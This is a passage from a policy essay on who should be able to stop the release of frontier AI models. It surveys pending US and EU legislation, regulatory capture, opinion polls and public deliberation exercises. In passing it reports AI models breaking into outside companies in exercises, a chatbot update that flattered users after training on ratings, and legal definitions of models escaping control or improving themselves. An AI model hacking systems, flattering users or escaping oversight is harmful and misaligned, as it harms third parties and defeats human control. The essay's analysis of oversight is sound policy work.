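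Drug and nuclear regulators show that an agency can learn enough to overrule a company, provided it can see the company's data. An agency has a weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because that is a question of values. Legislators could sensibly set the acceptable risk and leave an agency to judge whether a model stays within it. These roles overlap somewhat, since an agency that chooses what to test also chooses which harms matter.

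### A say for everyone affected

Each of these bodies answers to some people and not others. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin asked who should be included in a group that makes decisions. A group can't settle this by voting, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Goodin started from the familiar idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

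If the people affected by a decision are the ones who should vote on it, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over, because who is affected depends on the result. Suppose Americans vote on whether a company may release a model that could disrupt hospitals in Kenya. If they vote yes, Kenyans should have had a vote too. If they vote no, the release never affects Kenyans, who would then seem to have had no claim to take part.

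Goodin therefore argued for including everyone whom the decision might affect under any option the group might consider. Since a group can put almost anything on its agenda, this gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepted this as an ideal. Where it is impractical, outsiders could at least have a claim to compensation for the harm they suffer.

Giving everyone in the world a vote seems absurd for most decisions, because few people outside a town care where it builds a car park. The idea is less absurd for a frontier model, but it offers little practical guidance. Several current proposals would let the US Commerce Secretary stop a release, but the secretary answers to a president elected by a country with about 4% of the world's population. A global vote on each model is impossible, and equal votes would ignore how much each person stands to lose. In *Democracy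 and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people should have power in proportion to their stake. That seems fairer, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and a translator who expects to lose a career and a patient waiting for a cure would disagree about the result.

Being affected by a decision may also not be enough to entitle someone to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but none of them should get a vote on it. Similarly, a company has no right to block a rival's better chatbot, but it has a serious complaint if a model breaks into its database. People who lose jobs to AI fall somewhere between these cases, so whether they should have a say depends partly on whether one sees job loss as an injury or as ordinary competition.

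### When any laboratory can release

Leaving each developer to decide alone would be risky even if every developer cared only about the public. As Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), when several people can each take an action by themselves, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it.

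Suppose ten laboratories each have a similar model that is too dangerous to release. Each studies the risk honestly and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the model safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The other nine laboratories can judge the model correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. Requiring more laboratories to agree helps a great deal. In the table, each laboratory also has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

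| Laboratories that must approve | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of releasing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Two of ten | 9% | Almost 100% |
| Six of ten | 0.0003% | 99.99% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 60% |

Requiring a majority to approve works well for both kinds of model. Requiring all ten laboratories to approve has the opposite problem to letting any one of them decide, because a single mistaken laboratory can block something useful. The same would happen if ten large states could each keep a model off the market.

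Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position share their evidence, or defer to the group even when they privately disagree. If nine competent competitors with similar models have held back, a laboratory about to release its own should ask why.

The 40% figure assumes that laboratories make mistakes independently. Laboratories that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always erred together, the chance would be 5% under every rule, so a vote would not reduce it. Competition could instead raise the chance of at least one release, to 65% if the fear of falling behind doubled each laboratory's error rate to 10%.

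A single regulator solves the problem of having many deciders, but it would still make many decisions, and each one adds to the chance of a mistake. If it had a 5% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous model, it would probably approve at least one of the first fourteen. It would therefore need the power to withdraw models as well as approve them. Withdrawal doesn't work if a company has published the model's weights, the trained values that let anyone run a copy.

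### What the law requires now

American states have so far chosen disclosure laws, which require AI developers to explain what they are doing, over permission laws, which would require them to wait for approval.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't refuse a release, and a company can largely comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

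New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish a similar plan and report incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the emphasis on publishing safety plans as an emerging consensus. Publishing these plans is a useful start because it gives regulators and courts records to check. But a person who will never use the model can do little with a published plan except read it.

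The EU's AI Act combines disclosure with a power to act after a model is released, which is closer to a product recall than to a drug approval. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, but doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and by ordering it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

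California may soon go further. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to issue emergency shutdown orders and "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable successors with little human help. According to Hashim and colleagues, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December state senators introduced bills to temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans.

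### Approval without a statute

The US government already influences AI releases, although no law requires its approval. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review of frontier models before launch. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this formalises a practice of government approval.

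This arrangement's one strength is that the government controlled wider use as well as the first release, because it let a few customers use the model before deciding whether everyone could.

Its weakness is accountability. In August five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). In their letter, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), they argue that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute. Without one, a developer can't know in advance what it must prove, and the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. An official who can do favours for developers also has a conflict of interest.

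The informal system is still changing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Who could stop a release

By early December 2026, three bills that would replace this informal control with legal powers were before Congress. Amodei and the British government had also made proposals.

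| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what finding |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator, by withholding approval | No finding of danger, since a release needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Amodei's November plan | The government, which could also block training | The training is too risky |
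| Manchester Compact | Nobody directly; governments would agree on principles | None |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves a developer free to release a model unless the government intervenes. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the process in the July version. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final one for 90 days, which could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. The order could also cover development and internal use, so it could apply to a model that is never released.

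The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition excludes slow harm to a population, however large, so the Secretary could not use this power if a chatbot made 100,000 people seriously depressed over several years.

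The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems, because the text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk is arguably present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if no accident is near. A court would probably have to decide what Congress meant.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. It would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

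0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

so the model would pass, even if the people who would suffer the damage got none of the benefits. The US nuclear safety goals avoid this problem, because they limit the risk to a plant's neighbours however useful its electricity is.

The July text also doesn't clearly treat a large increase in users as a new decision. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model. Its examples include adding a feature and publishing the model's weights, but not growth in users. The regulator could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so it couldn't extend the rules to a smaller model even if half the country relied on it.

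Trahan revised the bill in November. The new version added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement and allowed states to set stricter rules.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act shifts the burden of proof to developers. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

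The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and tests give unclear results for one in five of both the dangerous and the safe models. If unclear cases go ahead, as they probably would under FRONTIER, one dangerous model and 19 safe ones reach the public. A licensing regime would keep the dangerous model from the public but delay the 19 safe ones. Waiting is clearly right if the dangerous model could cause a pandemic, and probably wrong if it would only give bad tax advice.

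The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described a separate emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger."

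The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is close to Goodin's fallback of compensating outsiders. A company that never bought a model could seek damages if the model broke into its computers, but someone who missed out on a first job probably couldn't, since the model did what the employer intended.

SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to build new models. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover an ordinary coding tool that improves a training program. A limit on computing power would avoid that question, because a regulator can measure computing power without deciding what counts as self-improvement.

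SAFE's biggest weakness is its timetable. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed the bill.

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training is the earliest intervention and the hardest to justify with evidence, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Amodei opposes a general pause.

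Britain's proposal has the broadest reach but the least force. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could help governments recognise each other's tests, but a government would still need its own law to stop a release.

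The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would have combined a power to block models with a ban on state AI laws. None of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws.

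That change has a drawback, since many state vetoes could block a good model. But the federal regulator might also do nothing, and then states would be the only backup. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft, the best federal framework proposed by July. But Bullock considered it harmful on balance, mainly because it would have overridden so many state laws.

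### Who pays the inspector

All three bills depend on inspectors whom the government may struggle to find. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text used a single line of its definitions to establish the official who would run the whole system. Lorica expects agencies to have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal from OpenAI, suggests that the task may be manageable because there are only about five frontier laboratories. It thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

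FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private assessors. Lorica compares such firms to the credit rating agencies that gave high grades to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis and were paid by the banks that created those investments. The July version of FRONTIER bars assessors that aren't independent of the AI industry, and an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too risky. But the developer would still hire its own assessor.

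Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Judging a language model is harder than measuring pollution, but an AI regulator could copy the payment system without waiting for better tests.

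### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture means a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out.

There are good reasons to be suspicious. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't, and its executives have a duty to its shareholders. Amodei has also been asking for government control for some time. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

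Careful drafting can address part of the charge. The July version of FRONTIER required independent verification only from developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up wouldn't have to pay for it. The wait in Amodei's plan would probably set back the leading companies most, since they build the strongest models first. It could still help a leader if it also slowed a rival that was catching up.

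A company can also use its influence to keep rules weak. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and wrote that it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. If Hashim is right, the draft is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion than the stricter plan Amodei published in November.

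The risk of regulatory capture is a strong argument against letting any developer write the rules, even one that asks for strict rules. But it is a weak argument for having no regulator, because developers would then make the decisions themselves without needing to influence anyone. Congress can reduce the risk by requiring that assessors be assigned centrally and that the reasons for each decision be published, and by letting outsiders as well as developers challenge an approval in court.

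### Regulating uses instead

Lorica's preferred alternative is to apply existing laws to AI within each industry. A medical regulator already knows the harm a missed tumour can do, and a bank examiner knows what happens when a payment system fails. Both can weigh a model's benefits in a particular job, which nobody can do well for a general-purpose chatbot. This approach also leaves most harmless uses alone and creates no powerful new agency for AI companies to capture.

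Sector regulation works best when a harm falls within one industry. No hospital or bank regulator was responsible for the exercises in which Claude models broke into outside companies, and the damage happened before anyone had put those models to a regulated use. Lorica makes an exception for this kind of risk and supports concrete security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and reports of serious incidents inside laboratories. Sector rules and rules for frontier models can therefore work together.

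Neither approach yet deals well with harm that builds up across industries, such as the loss of entry-level jobs. Each employer's decision may be lawful, and no single incident will meet FRONTIER's definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic's June proposals addressed such losses through wage insurance and a larger safety net, which would compensate people but give them no control over deployment. The Great American AI Act would have required disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a rule would not cover a company that stopped hiring beginners, so legislators would also need hiring figures to see the whole effect.

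## Surveys and public deliberations on who should decide

The bills before Congress would let a federal official stop a dangerous model, but the people affected may prefer that someone else make that decision. Pollsters have asked them who should decide, and a few companies have invited members of the public to help write rules for AI.

### What voters and researchers wanted in 2023

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Fewer than 2% of the 8,000 researchers they emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI.

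Voters and researchers rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms over the next decade or two, from lost privacy to human extinction. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than researchers did. Both groups thought disasters such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic disruption but would do more damage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the researchers were complacent or the voters alarmist.

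The survey then asked, "who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of both voters and researchers chose an answer that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose the companies, and the rest chose national governments. Voters were more likely to want AI progress slowed, and researchers to want it maintained or accelerated.

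The voters' preference for international management is less certain than it looks. Weighting the sample to resemble all registered voters made it less precise, by a factor that the researchers put at 2.8. It was therefore worth about

396 / 2.8 ≈ 141 people

which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The winning answer also joined very different things, since a treaty can bind a government and a charity can't. And people chose it after answering 36 questions about how AI might go wrong and none about its benefits. That could have made both groups more cautious, though it doesn't easily explain why they differed on pace.

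### How the question changes the answer

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five US polls in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop. The lowest and highest figures both come from September 2026. CBS News and YouGov asked what AI companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55% said slow down or stop. About a week later, Quinnipiac University offered the options of slowing or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of them. The difference is too large to be sampling error. Quinnipiac's wording gave people a reason to slow down and implied that the delay would be temporary.

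Questions about who should decide vary even more. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND in spring 2025 (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covers 47 countries. The polling company Verasight questioned 1,690 US adults in June 2026 for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

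| Survey | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Who should manage the risks; one choice of three | International bodies, over 50% of voters; companies, about 26% |
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI; one choice of seven | "None of the above", followed by partnerships |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Whether each of five bodies should regulate AI; people could agree with all five | International law 76%; industry, government and regulators together 71%; government or existing regulators 69%; industry 65%; a new independent regulator 64% |
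| Verasight | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety | Government 49%; companies 16%; not sure 35% |

The 47-country survey let people agree with more than one of its five options. The percentages for each option add up to 345, so the average respondent agreed with about 3.5 of them. Even regulation by the industry itself got 65%. Although 76% supported international law, they might not let an international body overrule their own government.

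The word "operate" in the RAND survey may have changed the answers, because someone could want the US government to decide whether a company may release a model without wanting officials to run it. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people considered the options and distrusted them all. Among those who picked an institution, partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business were the most popular. People who were more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

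Support for government authority in Verasight's results depended on whether the question assumed that a system was risky. 80% of people said the federal government should be able to block a system "found to pose a risk". Only 49% gave the government the final say in a dispute about safety, where the two sides may disagree about whether the system poses a risk at all. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence that people want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous model than that they want the government to judge which models are dangerous.

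A sponsor can also choose a comparison that almost guarantees the result. In September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a poll for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Voters of both parties said that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires, and "the public" is not a body that can approve or withdraw a model. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so a candidate who promises them a say in AI may not win their votes.

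Support for independent checks depends much less on how the question is worded. In Verasight's poll, 89% wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards. A 2025 Gallup survey, summarised in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. None of these questions mentioned cost or delay, but Gallup also found that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

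### Wanting a regulator without trusting it

Many Americans want the government to control AI and doubt that it can. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. If that figure and Verasight's 80% describe the same public, then at least

80 + 67 − 100 = 47%

want the government to be able to block a risky model while having little faith in how it regulates AI. The two views are compatible, since a person may want a fire brigade and still think the local one is badly run.

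Confidence in the government's ability to regulate also follows party loyalty. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. People may therefore be judging whoever is in office as well as the government's ability to regulate. An agency whose decisions depended less on the president might keep both parties' trust for longer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI.

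In early 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 25 countries outside the United States, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. That share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, according to Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025).

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that 37% of people in the median country trusted the United States to regulate AI and 48% did not. The median share was 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU and 44% trusted their own country, but fewer distrusted the EU. If a single government has to act first, people elsewhere would probably accept the EU more readily than the United States or China, the two countries that lead in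 AI. But trust doesn't give a regulator power over foreign companies, and the EU can withdraw a model only from its own market.

### Why rating answers is not enough

A poll records what people think before they have discussed a question with anyone who disagrees. Cooper argues that democratic legitimacy requires such discussion. On this view, a decision is legitimate if the people subject to it helped make it and contributed their reasons as well as their preferences.

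By that standard, a developer can't make its choices legitimate by choosing well. OpenAI's staff gave ChatGPT content filters that reflected particular values. Cooper points out that no company's workforce could be as varied as the societies that use its product, and that a small group of experts can't foresee every risk in other people's schools and workplaces, let alone speak for those people.

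When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for feedback by letting users approve or disapprove of an answer and suggest a better one. Cooper objects that this adjusts individual answers to individual users' tastes but doesn't let people discuss what a good answer would be, or whether the chatbot belongs in a particular setting. A teacher whose pupils use ChatGPT may have no answer to rate, and a pupil who gets a finished essay may rate it highly. The flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI had trained partly on such ratings, suggests that ratings can be misleading even about users' own interests.

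Cooper wants researchers to work out who should belong to the groups that deliberate, create ways for members to talk to developers and each other, and connect the groups' decisions to how developers train models. The first task is the hardest, because it raises the old problem of deciding who counts as affected. Cooper doesn't say what should happen when a group tells a company not to release something and the company disagrees.

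### A constitution written by the public

Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to connect public views to training. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles, which its own employees had compiled. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they created a public version:

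1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.
2. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant or impossible, leaving 275 statements.
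4. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the team kept the statements that both groups liked.
5. Anthropic trained one small model on the resulting principles and another on its own constitution, then compared them.

To measure agreement in the fourth step, the researchers multiplied the two groups' support:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. If the groups are the same size, a statement that everyone in group A and 70% of group B support scores 0.70 and fails, while one with 86% and 85% support scores 0.73 and passes, although about 85% of people overall support each. The rule keeps a majority from overriding a minority that disagrees strongly, but it also leaves out the questions that people most need a way to decide. For example, participants disagreed over whether AI should put the common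 good or individual liberty first, so the public constitution included neither view.

About half of the public constitution's ideas matched Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics the researchers tested, especially disability and physical appearance.

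The experiment was useful, but participants deliberated very little. They voted on one another's statements without ever having a conversation. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, and they cast about 38 on average. The screening also excluded people who hadn't followed the news about AI, though AI may affect some of them most. The researchers excluded them because people in unscreened trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

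The model based on public input was only a test, but in March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the research, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company replaced its 2023 constitution with one that relies more on explaining its reasons to the model, according to *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following*.

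Participants in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* project had no say in who could use Claude. The paper's examples of statements that moderators removed include "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record", which is a proposal about deployment. The moderators had reason to exclude it because they wanted principles for how a chatbot should behave. But a process that accepts only such principles can't produce a recommendation to delay a release.

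### What other companies asked

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, stating from the start that the results would not be binding. One team asked Americans to write guidelines for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Konya and colleagues (2023) report that the process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the guidelines. Public consultation can therefore be quick and cheap enough to fit into a normal product launch.

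In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. Participants also wanted to allow more political material tailored to individuals, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale persuasion. That may have been wise, but it shows that OpenAI kept the final say.

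In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum. Participants read background material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Most came to accept chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users knew about it. In 2025, the lab ran a forum for several companies, including Meta, on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

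Governments have organised deliberations too. In early 2024, Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. By then, negotiators had agreed the main content of the AI Act.

These exercises influenced how some models behave, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have not reported delaying, limiting or withdrawing a product because of one. The companies had usually decided to release a chatbot before they consulted the public, and they mostly asked how it should talk, which matters little to someone who can't find a first job.

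### Do people know enough to decide?

One argument against giving the public more power is that many people know little about AI. In the 47-country survey, about half of the people said they didn't feel they understood AI or when and how it is used (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*). The survey also found that 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country, including many people in EU countries that had recently adopted the AI Act. When Verasight asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge the safety of a particular model, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

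James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they knew more. Researchers survey a random sample, then bring participants together and give them briefing material that people on different sides have checked. Participants talk in small groups led by neutral moderators, question competing experts, and answer the survey again. Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions.

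Deliberative polling can change participants' views. Between 1996 and 1998, Texas electricity companies used it to ask customers how to meet future demand, and the average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In a 2019 experiment, America in One Room, more than 500 US voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, and by much more than a control group did.

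This is good evidence that ordinary people can deal with a complicated subject if they have time and information. It suggests that Anthropic could have briefed people who knew little about AI instead of excluding them. But Fishkin has tested a method he invented, and a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement. Deliberation also can't supply facts that nobody has, such as how likely a particular model is to cause a disaster.

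Deliberation reduces a sponsor's influence over framing but doesn't eliminate it. Balanced briefings help people recognize a loaded question, but the sponsor still decides which questions to ask. A company could run an excellent discussion of how its chatbot should talk to 13-year-olds without ever asking whether they should have access to it. Giving participants some control over the agenda, or letting a regulator choose the questions, could help.

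The Texas polls also had an advantage over the AI exercises because the state's regulator required the electricity companies to consult their customers when planning. The companies couldn't easily ignore the answers, and several then invested in wind power. Ireland went further in 2016, when its parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens to discuss abortion, among other subjects. The assembly's recommendations weren't binding, but the government had promised to respond to each of them. A referendum followed in 2018, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. An AI company could easily make a similar promise by agreeing to publish its reasons before releasing a product against a panel's advice.

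Even a well-run panel with real influence may leave out most of the people affected. Anthropic recruited only Americans, but people in many countries use Claude. Recruiting from more countries would not be enough. In Digital Watch Observatory's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), a record of a session at an AI summit in India, the researcher Jibu Elias says major AI systems don't support the languages of many tribal communities. Members of those communities could join a panel only if its organisers provided interpreters, and perhaps travelled to meet them.
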